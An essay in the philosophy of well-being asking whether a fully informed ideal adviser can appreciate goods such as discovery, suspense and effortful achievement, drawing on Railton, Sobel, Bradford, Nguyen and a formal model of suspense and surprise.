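# Can a fully informed ideal adviser appreciate goods that depend on ignorance and struggle?

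## What an ideal adviser is and why theories of well-being use one

In the philosophy of well-being, an ideal adviser is an imagined version of a person, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning, whose wishes for the actual person are a guide to what is good for that person. Well-being here means how well a life goes for the one who lives it, which can differ from how moral or admirable the life is. Several well-known modern theories use such an adviser, or something close to it. An old objection is that the adviser knows too much. Someone who knows everything cannot be surprised, be unsure, or work hard to find something out, and so perhaps cannot judge lives that contain these things.

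Suppose Ana, a mathematician, has worked for two years on a proof. Her ideal adviser already has the proof and must judge whether Ana would be better off if someone gave it to her. She would have the theorem today and could move on to other work, but she would never have found it herself. The adviser knows every line of the proof, Ana's abilities and temperament, and how the coming years would go either way. But because the adviser has nothing left to find, it may be unable to give Ana's finding the proof its proper weight. This doubt is about whether the adviser's judgment would be accurate, not about who has the right to act on it. It matters for any AI able to remove most hardship from people's lives. Under a design such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, so judgments like this one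 would determine which hardships remain.

### From actual desires to informed ones

The ideal adviser comes from an attempt to repair a simpler theory of well-being, the plain desire theory. On this theory, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Part of its appeal is that it is hard to see how a woman could benefit from being given things she doesn't care about and never will.

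But people want things by mistake. A thirsty man who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it. In Heathwood's example, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently become severely allergic to cherries. People can also fail to want what would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tried it but has no wish to try it. His lack of interest hardly shows that pineapple would do him no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* has a more serious case. An orphan who began training as a monk in early childhood may stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, so he stays, though his life might well go better outside. A list of facts about kitchens and gardens would probably not help him much, because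 he has no idea how those lives would feel.

The usual repair is to ask what a person would want if better informed. Henry Sidgwick considered this idea in the seventh edition of *Methods of Ethics* (1907). He had noticed that some conduct changes people's desires until they prefer a lesser good to a greater one, and that a person can live this way contentedly for a whole life. To avoid this problem, he wrote, one would have to identify a man's good on the whole with what he would now desire if all the consequences of every course open to him were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination". Sidgwick did not finally endorse the formula, as Heathwood notes, but it inspired John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tied a person's good to the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts and having a sense of what carrying out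 each plan would be like.

In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt turned the idea into something closer to a test. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), he counts a desire as rational if it would survive exposure to all the relevant available information in "an ideally vivid way". The person takes in the information while alert, in plenty of detail, more than once if necessary, and without doubting that it is true. Brandt's informed person is therefore certain of the information by definition, which matters little in the bleach example but more in Ana's case. "Available" information is whatever the science of the person's time could supply. One question in the notes is why truths that science has not yet discovered should not count too. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, counts them all.

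Heathwood argues that the plain desire theory can handle the pie without this repair. Eating it is good in itself for the man who craves it, but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate many of his other desires. The same goes for bleach. This seems right for these two cases, but the monk is harder for the plain theory. He has no desire that would lead him to the garden, so the theory would have to count desires that he would acquire only after he had left.

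### Railton's definition

On full information accounts, a person's good depends on what they would want, or want for their actual self, if fully informed. Later critics most often target Railton's account, which proceeds in steps.

1. Start with the actual person, A, with all of A's ignorance and confusion.
2. Give A "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers", together with full information about A's body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, and about the laws of nature. A has now become A+, whose knowledge of himself and his surroundings is complete and vivid, and who makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends.
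3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. What A+ wants for himself is beside the point.
4. Collect the facts about A and A's situation that lead A+ to his answer. These facts give A what Railton calls an objective interest, and a thing is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest of this kind.

A+'s answers also yield a ranking, so A's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for A. The definition does not specify what A+ cares about. If A+'s ultimate aims differ from A's, the difference must come from knowing more and imagining better.

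Railton's example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, and that tourists often don't notice dehydration. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration, while clear liquids would soon make him feel better and ease the homesickness too. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, and considers that along with the effects of continued dehydration. He would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act as if he did. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he does not want them. Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids. Tad drinks them and feels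 better, while Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, so Railton attributes the difference to how well each man's wants matched his interests.

Lonnie's case is an easy one for the theory. Clear liquids would do him just as much good if he knew all that Lonnie-Plus knows, whereas Ana can find a proof only while she lacks it. The liquids are also only a means to health. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presses this second point with David, another miserable traveller, who is about to turn on a dull radio programme and does not know of a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that music is good for David in itself. If an observer cannot tell that the idealized David would send him to the festival, Zhuang argues, the account threatens to become circular. If the observer infers it from David's present love of music,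 the account misses people who have never heard any and would be captivated. If the observer instead infers it from the music lover David would become, it is unclear why that should count as a reason for David as he is now. The worry about observers looks like the weakest part, since there could be a fact about David's good that no one is in a position to know. The worry about the changed David is more serious, and Railton's roundabout question is meant to address it.

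### The advice model and the conditional fallacy

The simpler test of what the informed person wants for themselves fails even in trivial cases. Someone who hopes to see a film tonight has a good reason to look up the times, but someone who already knows them has no wish to do so. By this test, looking up the times would do the filmgoer no good. Railton makes the general point in a footnote. A+ presumably wants no more information, because there is none left to get, but he might still want to want more if he were in the place of the less informed A.

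Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, credits Robert Shope with identifying it, in 1978, across a wide range of subjects. It arises when someone analyses a claim by means of an "if" statement and overlooks what the "if" part would change. Here the faulty analysis reads:

*x* is good for A if and only if, were A fully informed, A would want *x*.

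Making A fully informed removes the ignorance that gave A a reason to want *x*. A fully informed Ana already has the proof, so she has no wish to find it. The analysis therefore implies that finding it is worth nothing to the real Ana, whatever the merits of finding it.

The advice model avoids this because it relies on what the ideal adviser wants the actual person to want. Robertson discusses David Sobel's 2001 example of a food with a taste so unusual that anyone who has tried it is glad to have done so and never wants it again. The adviser has tasted it and so has no reason to eat it again, but can still recommend it to a version of itself that has not. Sobel calls a reason fragile if the actual person has it and the idealized person lacks it. Ana's reason to look for her proof is a clear example.

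The advice model also helps where the informed self has acquired wants for things that would not benefit the actual person. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's example of caviar, which Griffin might want if his palate were educated but which would do him no good now. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The informed self's desire for a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well, and as an adviser he can want such problems for himself without wanting them for the labourer.

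The fallacy seems to recur in some cases. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), describes a man whose strongest desire is never to become stupider than he has been, and to die if he does. His idealized self keeps the desire. If asked what he would want if he were to find himself in the man's condition, the idealized self would want to die, because his own abilities would have dropped enormously, although the actual man has lost nothing. One repair in the post is to have A+ reason on the supposition that he is A, and always has been. That looks adequate for this example, but Railton concedes more broadly that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside when he considers what he would want in A's place. He compares this to the way merely asking people about their preferences can alter them, and he treats it as a measurement problem that calls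 for caution but does not by itself justify scepticism. The interference is probably slight with Lonnie, but an adviser already familiar with Ana's proof would have much more to set aside.

### What full information includes

An adviser with only textbook facts would be of limited use, and most defenders of these theories require more. Shemmer explains why with a choice between two films. The person choosing needs to know both what the films are like and how each would affect them, and only someone who has experienced the films could know the latter. His formulation of the full information account therefore requires that the informed person has experienced every life available to them. Sobel says that the purpose of information and experience is to provide an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best,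 in which the taster cleans their palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each, and tries them in varying order.

This requirement is that the adviser know what an experience is like, meaning how it feels to the person who has it, as opposed to facts about it. Sidgwick's phrase about imagination already includes the requirement, as does Rawls's review of what each plan would be like to carry out. The monk example shows why it is hard to give up. An adviser as unfamiliar with gardens as the monk is could not appreciate the gardener's life. To appreciate an option is to grasp it well enough, including how it feels from inside, to give it its proper weight.

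Railton gives A+ unlimited imagination and vivid knowledge but, unlike Shemmer, does not say that A+ has lived the lives in question. The difference hardly matters for ice cream, but it matters for Ana. An adviser who must have lived her two years of work must at some time have lacked the proof, while an adviser who relies on imagination has to imagine lacking the proof while knowing it. Robertson suggests in a footnote that in some cases an adviser may need to be only relevantly informed, not fully informed, and could recognise that a person is ignorant of something while sharing the ignorance. Such an adviser would lack the proof, as Ana does, but would also know less about whether her approach can succeed, which is one of the things she would most like an adviser to tell her.

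### Two readings of the verdict

On the constitutive reading, the adviser's verdict makes something good for a person, whereas on the evidential reading it is only a sign of what is good for them.

Sobel puts the constitutive reading at the centre of subjective theories of well-being. On this reading, the right sort of desire grounds the truth about a person's good and does not merely track it. He and David Enoch disagree about why the right sort should be an idealized desire. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* likewise distinguishes preferences that constitute welfare from preferences that are evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether purely hypothetical desires can constitute a person's good. If something would benefit a person who does not want it, just because they would want it if informed, then according to the entry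 the theory is really a list of objective goods, and desires are the means of finding out what is on the list.

Railton does not fit neatly among desire theorists, despite his reputation as one. In his account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make it true that clear liquids are good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wish follows from those facts. Railton compares this to a physicist with ideal information who assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of uranium decay because that is the objective probability. On this view, an adviser who failed to appreciate what finding the proof would be for Ana could be wrong about what is good for her. On the constitutive reading, there is no separate fact about which the adviser could be wrong, so a critic would have to show that the adviser was not fully informed.

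## Which goods depend on ignorance and which on struggle

Finding a proof, as Ana hopes to, takes both ignorance and effort. Other goods need only one of the two. A twist ending requires no effort from the audience, but it works only on people who don't know it is coming. Running a marathon takes effort even if the runner knows the course, the weather and her finishing time to within a few minutes.

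An ignorance-dependent good is one that a person can have only while not knowing something. This includes surprise and discovery, which require ignorance just beforehand and end it when they occur. An effort-dependent good is one that a person can have only by doing something difficult for them. Whether other people would find it difficult doesn't matter, so some very impressive performances don't qualify because they are easy for the performer.

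### What a person may not know

Suspense and hope depend on not knowing how something will turn out. Someone can hope that a friend's operation has gone well only until the surgeon tells her the result, and after that she is relieved or grieving.

A person may instead know that there is something to learn without knowing its content, as with a first reading, a surprise or a discovery. A reader can enjoy rereading a novel but can't read it for the first time again. In a detective story, ignorance of the outcome and ignorance of the content largely coincide, but in mathematics they often don't. Ana may be almost certain that her theorem is true and still have no idea how the proof goes.

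Ignorance of alternatives is harder to assess. Innocence depends on it, and an undivided way of life is supposed to as well. The good in the life of a monk who has never had any idea of life outside depends on his ignorance only if part of its value is that other lives have never occurred to him. If the good is his devotion, he could know about other lives and still have it, since people who enter monasteries in middle age are also devoted.

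Finally, some goods depend on people not knowing what they can do. A climber can't find out whether she can manage a route if she already knows. Some courage also depends on ignorance. Walking across a frozen lake takes no courage from someone who knows that the ice will hold. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade knows what will happen, and few acts are braver. Courage requires having something to lose, but a person can be just as brave when the loss is certain.

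### Ignorance as a part and ignorance as a cause

A patient may sleep well because she has not heard the result of a scan, but a sedative or a calm temperament could have given her the same sleep if she had known. Suspense about a match, by contrast, requires not knowing the result. A drug might give someone who knows the final score a racing heart and damp palms, but that person would still not be in suspense.

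This suggests a test, which is whether something else could bring about the good in a person who had the knowledge. If it could, ignorance was only a cause of the good; if not, the good consists partly in not knowing. Ignorance is only a cause when a gymnast performs better because not having seen her rivals' marks keeps her composed, or when a patient's pain eases after a sugar pill. Suspense, hope, surprise, discovery and testing oneself all consist partly in not knowing. Innocence can mean a carefree mood, which could have other causes, or being innocent of something, which consists partly in not knowing about it.

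The objection to the all-knowing adviser applies to goods that consist partly in not knowing. It does not apply to a good night's sleep, because an adviser who has read a patient's scan can still know what sleeping well is like.

### A model of suspense and surprise

Economists have described exactly how knowledge removes two of these goods. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, model an audience that learns step by step which of several outcomes is the true one, such as which player wins or which guest at a country house is the murderer. The audience revises its beliefs correctly at each step, so its present belief always equals the average of the beliefs it might hold next. Suspense grows with the expected spread of the next belief, and surprise grows with the distance between the last belief and the present one. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the audience gives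 to one player's winning at time *t*, then

suspense at time *t* increases with the expected value of (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²,

surprise at time *t* increases with (*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁)².

Viewers feel suspense before they learn what happens and surprise afterward. Suspense also depends on events that never happen. A free kick that goes wide barely changes each team's odds of winning, so it surprises nobody, but the seconds before it are tense because the ball might go in.

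In a best-of-three match between equals, belief that a given player will win starts at 0.5. If she wins the first game, she loses the match only if she loses the other two, which has a probability of 0.25, so belief rises to 0.75. If she loses the first game, belief falls to 0.25.

| Game | Belief before | Belief after | Squared change | Chance the game takes place | Expected squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
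| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 2 (if she lost game 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 or 0 | 0.0625 | same game | same term |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The expected squared changes add up to 0.25. A viewer who already knows the winner holds a belief of 1 or 0 throughout the match, so every change is zero, however well the players perform.

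Ely and colleagues prove that every way of releasing the result gives the same expected total, here 0.25, provided that the audience knows the result by the end. They call this total a "budget of variance". (They add up the changes for both players, which doubles it to 0.5.) Matches differ in how they spread the budget over time. Spreading it helps because the model assumes diminishing returns, so one huge jump in belief is worth less than several moderate ones. In the simplest version, each period is worth the square root of its squared change. The best-of-three match is worth 0.25 + 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 on average, while announcing the winner all at once is worth 0.5. No other way of releasing the result over three periods yields more expected surprise, starting from even odds. A format designed for suspense could do better, at about 0.87, by spreading the variance evenly and never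 letting the match end early.

A viewer can lose much of a match's excitement without learning who won. Ely and colleagues note that it is self-defeating to ask whether a recorded game was exciting before deciding to watch it. Suppose a friend says only that a best-of-three match went to a third game. The viewer then knows that whoever wins the first game will lose the second, so the viewer's estimate of each player's chance of winning stays at 0.5 until the third game, when it moves by 0.5. Without the hint, the estimate would have moved by 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, twice as much in total.

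The model has some empirical support. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition of suspense with a task based on blackjack and found that it explained people's responses well. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) found that minute-by-minute television audiences for English Premier League matches depend partly on suspense and surprise.

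But the model covers only cases where the audience has a complete list of possible outcomes from the start. In the country-house example, Ely and colleagues stipulate that the murderer is always someone the reader has already met, so they don't have to model possibilities that have never occurred to the reader. Ana's proof probably depends on an idea that has never occurred to her, so she has no earlier probability for it to measure a distance from. The monk's ignorance of other lives falls outside the model for the same reason.

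Uncertainty about an outcome does not always make for a good experience either. Someone waiting for news of an operation may be as unsure of the result as a spectator at a cup final, but Ely and colleagues note that people in that position are in no mood for entertainment.

### Obstacles, difficulty and striving

People usually regard effort as a burden they accept to get what they want, so it needs explaining how effort could be part of what they want. Bernard Suits, a philosopher of games, began by observing that players accept inefficient means on purpose. In his short definition, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, he distinguishes a game's prelusory goal, which one can describe without mentioning the game, from winning, which makes sense only within it. The prelusory goal of a marathon is to get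 to a certain spot. Nguyen (2019) points out in *Games and the Art of Agency* that runners usually don't care about being at that spot, or they would take a taxi.

Suits contrasts games with technical activity, in which people use efficient means to reach something worth having however they get it. Nguyen adds that people can approach even academic research as a game in Suits's sense. Whether giving Ana the proof would help her therefore depends partly on why she is working on it. It would help if she needs the theorem only as a step towards other results, but it would be like the taxi if she also wants to find the proof herself.

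Suits's definition describes what players do but does not explain why it would be good for them. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers an explanation that she develops at length in her book *Achievement*. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that culminates in a product. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement for a climber but not for a helicopter passenger. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people. Bradford explains the value of achievements with a form of perfectionism, the theory that exercising certain characteristically human capacities is good in itself. She counts the will among these capacities, so difficulty adds to an achievement's value because difficult activity exercises the will extensively.

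Bradford draws part of her evidence from hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle 2019) discusses a more extreme case from the book, a utopia where people get everything they need at the touch of a button and a pill cures boredom. Bradford argues that if people there would still invent challenges for themselves, the challenges must be worth choosing for their own sake. This is decent evidence about what people would choose, but weaker evidence about what would be good for them, since they might go on choosing challenges out of habit. Bradford also doesn't think that people should make everything harder. They have little reason to wash clothes on a washboard, because other things matter more, and many of those are achievements too.

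Nguyen thinks much of the value lies in the experience of the struggle. He distinguishes achievement play, which is playing to win, from striving play, which is taking on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He used to play racquetball against his wife, and they were evenly matched. Suppose a professional had offered free lessons to him alone. Someone who only wanted to win should accept, but Nguyen could quite reasonably refuse, because the lessons would spoil the games. During a game, however, he has to try wholeheartedly to win, or there is no struggle to enjoy.

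Nguyen also argues that only the player can have some of these experiences. A spectator can admire how neatly a chess move solves a problem on the board, but the player can also feel her abilities only just meeting the demand. This is close to the central worry about the ideal adviser, though Nguyen is comparing players with spectators, and a spectator may have played many games herself.

The two views differ when the struggle fails. On Bradford's definition, a mathematician who never completes her proof has not achieved it, whereas someone who took up the problem for the sake of striving may still have had most of what she wanted from it. Ana is probably not a pure striver, because a pure striver would be quite content with ten more years of failing to find the proof.

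Some kinds of difficulty add nothing to the value of an achievement. Dunkle notes that if difficulty as such made an achievement more valuable, a scholar could improve the achievement of writing an essay by first injecting capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under the skin. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji 2018) adapts a more troubling case from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William has schooling, freedom and time, and writes classics. Judith has household chores, ridicule and a forced marriage, and manages some middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If effort is what counts, hers may be the more valuable achievement, leaving aside the quality of the poems. Bradford can reply that it is deeply impressive for Judith to write anything at all. But Hirji observes that most of Judith's difficulty lies in getting to write, while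 most of William's lies in the writing. Only the difficulty of the writing itself does much to develop a poet, and whether a hardship develops the person in this way looks like a better guide to its worth than the amount of effort it demands.

The violinist Jascha Heifetz presents the opposite problem, because he could play Paganini's caprices without apparent effort. Bradford's account implies that this is no achievement for him, which is hard to believe. Dunkle would instead measure difficulty by the effort comparable performers would need, and Hirji's test is whether an activity takes one of a person's capacities to its limit. Heifetz's playing can count as an achievement on either proposal, but it is still not an effort-dependent good, since he can have it without finding anything difficult.

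### Exertion and the chance of failure

"Difficult" can also mean either that a task takes intense effort or that it is unlikely to succeed. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, imagines a dying boy who wants his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire from it, and his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father knows how to do his task, but it will take a great deal of intense effort. The mother will try no harder than she would anyway, but she is quite likely to fail. Von Kriegstein calls the father's task hard and proposes that the mother's is difficult in the second sense.

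Advance knowledge of success affects these two struggles differently. If someone reliable tells the father that the fire will be burning by nightfall, he still has to do all the chopping, and he can still gain whatever good there is in hard work. If the mother learns for certain that she will hit both home runs, the feat is still just as unlikely for a weekend player, but it no longer tests her because she can't find out whether she is up to it. Struggle that is valuable as a test therefore depends on ignorance as well as effort, while struggle that is valuable as exertion depends only on effort. If Ana learned on good authority that she would eventually find the proof, she would lose the test but keep the work and the discovery, and many mathematicians would probably accept that.

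A real chance of failure also means that some people must fail. If an organiser secretly made sure that every attempt succeeded, participants would soon expect to succeed. Ely and colleagues describe the same problem for a sports channel that shows only games with comeback victories. The audience would never be surprised by a comeback, so the channel has to show some dull games too.

### Whether ignorance is itself bad for people

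All of this assumes that a good can be worth the ignorance it requires. In *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, Kauppinen (2022) challenges this assumption, beginning with children whom cults and totalitarian states keep from learning about the world. Even if their guru is benevolent and they grow up happy and successful, something important seems to be missing from their lives. If ignorance were bad in itself, every good that depends on it would come with some harm.

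Kauppinen does not go that far. He holds that it is good in itself for people to reach, by competent inquiry, an understanding of fundamental matters that lets them explain how things are connected. Knowing an isolated fact, such as how salty the Atlantic is, is not good in itself, so not knowing it is no loss. Lacking understanding of fundamental matters is bad only as the absence of a good, and neither adds to a life's value nor reduces it. But people who inquire incompetently and fail to understand are worse off, consequences aside, than if they had never started.

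This doesn't undermine most of the examples. Who won a match and who committed the murder in a novel are isolated facts, and so is the result of a friend's operation, provided that the person hoping for good news isn't avoiding the evidence. Not knowing one's own abilities is a more serious gap, because Kauppinen considers self-understanding especially valuable for deciding how to act, but testing those abilities is a way to close it. Discovery also ends in understanding, and he holds that working out something like the circulation of the blood for oneself is a greater achievement than learning it at medical school. However, a medical student understands it sooner, and this delay in understanding counts against Ana's two years of searching.

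Innocence and the undivided life are the weakest candidates for goods that depend on ignorance. The monk does not understand his own society or the lives he might lead in it, and this is a loss even if he is content. His life need not be bad, since other goods may make up for what he lacks, but on Kauppinen's view an unexamined life needs a great deal of luck to go well. Some goods even consist partly in knowing. Kauppinen argues that people can hardly be friends with someone without correctly believing that this person is well disposed towards them. A man whose supposed friends secretly despise him may be happy because he doesn't know it, but he does not have their friendship.

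Kauppinen is also sceptical about struggle for its own sake. He asks whether reaching the top of Everest would be good for a climber who took no pleasure in it and would not have minded failing. He grants that the beauty of a skilful climb may make it worthwhile, but he thinks that an "inelegant, stupid, laborious, and joyless climb" does the climber no good, however difficult it is. The example is slightly unfair because it is unrealistic, as few people who reach the top would not have minded failing, but it still challenges Bradford's claim that effort is valuable whatever it produces. Ana's search would be good for her on either view, even if someone else already has the proof, because it would give her her own understanding, which she can use in further work.

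## The objection, premise by premise

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, describes the objection to the all-knowing adviser as familiar: someone who knows everything can never be surprised or encounter anything new, and so cannot know how that feels, "but then he is not fully informed". He attributes it to papers by David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995). Don Loeb published a related criticism in 1995. Applied to an ideal adviser, the argument has four premises.

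1. The adviser's verdict counts only if the adviser appreciates every option.
2. No one can appreciate certain options without knowing what they are like.
3. A person can know what it is like not to know something, or to find something difficult, only from being in that condition.
4. Full information and unlimited powers rule that condition out.

So the adviser either lacks some information or cannot appreciate some options. If Ana's adviser has her proof, it cannot know what finding the proof would be like. If it lacks the proof, it may be able to know this, but it is not fully informed. Baker's wording strengthens the objection because he counts knowing what surprise is like as information, so an adviser who knew everything else would still not be fully informed.

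### Appreciating every option

Premise 1 comes from the best reason for idealizing, so critics haven't invented the demand. In his 2009 defence of idealization, Sobel borrows Sidgwick's phrase "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". People who want something without such a forecast want it, in a sense, only as they falsely imagine it. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't supply the forecast. A defender who drops premise 1 therefore needs some other reason to prefer the adviser's wishes to Ana's own.

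It is less clear how much appreciation is enough. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adapts Railton's adviser to rank lives by how satisfying they are from the inside. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at once. But nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once either, and people compare them all the time. This seems a fair reply to anyone who insists on simultaneous appreciation, but it doesn't help an adviser who has never had one of the experiences being compared.

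Sobel's 1994 paper makes a stronger claim than premise 2. According to a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 on ideal advisers and Yudkowsky's CEV, Sobel holds that only someone who has lived certain lives can judge them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel's example is first kisses. An adviser can't learn what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like by having them one after another, because after the first few, the next is no longer like a first kiss. Similarly, Ana might find her proof next spring by one route or in three years by another, and an adviser who has already found it once can't find it afresh.

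Premise 2 requires only that the adviser know what an option is like, however it came to know. The premise is very plausible for suspense, where most of the good lies in the experience. For achievements, its plausibility depends on what makes them valuable. If Bradford is right that difficult activity is good because it exercises the will, the adviser could perhaps work out how much Ana's search exercises hers without knowing how it feels, much as a doctor can measure how hard a patient's heart is working. If Nguyen is right that much of the value lies in experiencing the struggle, that measurement would leave out much of what makes the search valuable.

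### Being in the condition

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* extends the worry from ignorance to character. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easier, because eating liquorice doesn't give anyone new tastes. But each of these lives develops some sensibilities and stifles others, and a normal person can fully appreciate either life only if they already have the right sensibilities. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so thoroughly between them that it had no settled personality with which to prefer one.

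Ana's case is simpler in this respect. She and her adviser can have the same temperament and tastes, and differ only in what they know and how well they think. The adviser starts out as Ana, so it should remember her two years without the proof and what it was like to be stuck. But it doesn't remember finding the proof, because the idealization supplied the proof. Premise 3 is therefore less obvious than it looks. If having once been ignorant is enough, the adviser already knows part of what it needs, and would have to get the rest from imagination or from other discoveries Ana has made.

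### Information and ability

Railton gives A+ both full information, which removes ignorance, and unlimited cognitive and imaginative powers, which remove difficulty. The objection therefore contains two arguments, and a theory could avoid one but not the other.

An adviser with all the information but only Ana's ordinary abilities could never be surprised, but it might still struggle to follow a long proof with every line in front of it, as students do. If the adviser instead had unlimited powers of reasoning but knew only what Ana knows, it would follow any proof at once. It could still be in suspense during a tennis match, though, because it could not deduce the winner from the score at one set all.

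Both arguments apply to Ana's search. An adviser with full information would already have the proof. An adviser with unlimited reasoning would derive it almost immediately, because it follows from axioms and theorems Ana already knows. That adviser would have made a discovery of a sort, but without any struggle. A theory would have to limit both the adviser's information and its reasoning powers to leave it in anything like Ana's position.

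The argument from ability applies only to research, chess and other work where the difficulty is mainly in the thinking, because the powers that Railton mentions are mental. Nothing in his definition implies that A+ would find a marathon easy.

Several theories idealize less than Railton's does. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only freedom from false beliefs, and that David Lewis required a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. On either version, Ana's counterpart could lack the proof. So could Brandt's informed person, if "available" information means what current science can supply and no one has found the proof yet. That person would presumably still know the result of last night's match. Brandt's test may also expose people to the same information several times, and Campbell reports Loeb's objection that the number of repetitions can change a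 person's reactions, leaving them bored, bitter or indifferent. This problem matters most for goods that depend on novelty.

Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which people know everything they are capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. The adviser would then not have to be both sympathetic and obtuse, but this helps little with Ana's case, since she is presumably capable of knowing her proof.

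A more direct solution is to give the adviser only the relevant information, as Robertson suggests for some cases. But as Baker points out, if a theory explains reasons by what an ideal agent would choose, specifying in advance which facts are relevant to those reasons would make it circular. A theory of a person's good seems to face the same difficulty. If we withheld the proof from the adviser on the grounds that finding it would be good for Ana, we would be assuming the answer we wanted from the adviser.

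### Whether an omniscient agent can deliberate

Baker's own argument is about deliberation, not what experiences are like. An omniscient agent knows, of every possible action, whether she will do it. But someone who already knows what she will do can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it, because there is nothing left to settle. Any rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, so no perfectly rational agent is omniscient.

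One reply is that people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. Baker accepts this and restricts his claim to knowledge from other sources, such as brain scans, psychological laws or an oracle. Another reply is that someone who knows from long experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline can still sensibly consider whether to finish it, because this time might be different. Baker answers by restricting his claim further, to cases of certainty. He argues that an omniscient agent would be certain of everything, because she would know that she was omniscient and that any evidence against her beliefs must be misleading.

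If he is right, deliberation, like suspense and hope, requires a person not to be certain of something. His diagnosis also fits the familiar objection. Theories of this kind assume that one agent could perfectly perform all the separate activities of good deliberation at once, such as gathering evidence and imagining consequences, but "some procedures, upon reaching perfection, block others".

Baker does not apply his argument to theories of personal good, including Railton's. He says only that he has a hunch that it is a problem for some such theories and not others. It probably isn't much of a problem for Railton's, which asks what A+ would want A to want, because wanting something doesn't require deliberating about it. Lonnie-Plus could be certain that he will recommend clear liquids and still want Lonnie to drink them. The argument would be a problem for an adviser who had to deliberate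 to reach a verdict. But even an adviser who escaped it might be unable to appreciate Ana's search.

### An impossible, silent or biased adviser

Critics can draw three conclusions from the objection. The strongest is that the ideal adviser is impossible. Rosati argues that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent, although Norlin thinks she shows only that trying to imagine such a person leads to "vexing problems". Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full information approach "unworkable". Bramble, reviewing *From Valuing to Value*, the 2016 collection that reprints the paper, quotes Sobel's doubts about "uniting the experience of all lives we could lead into a single consciousness". This worry is partly about the number of lives, whereas the objection from ignorance requires only one good that the adviser cannot know first-hand. Even if there is such a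 good, the adviser is impossible only if full information includes knowing what everything is like. If it includes only facts, the adviser can exist but will fail to appreciate some options.

A more modest conclusion is that the adviser has no verdict on those options. It could tell Ana that her current approach leads nowhere, but not whether she would be better off if someone gave her the proof. It might also give conflicting answers. Campbell quotes J. David Velleman's 1988 point that there may be many ways to alter a person so that she knows everything, which could lead to different wishes. A version of Ana who became fully informed by finding the proof might advise her differently from one who read it, and "if she were fully informed" doesn't specify which of them to ask.

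Sobel has softened his position. King (2019), in a review of *From Valuing to Value*, notes that the bleak prognosis of the 1994 paper fits awkwardly with the 2009 defence of idealization. According to Bramble, a postscript in the collection suggests that one mind may not have to hold all the lives, since it might be enough to compare some pairs of possible futures in series, without comparing every option with every other. This eases the problem of having too many lives to consider, but it doesn't help Ana, who has only two futures to compare, one of which the adviser cannot appreciate.

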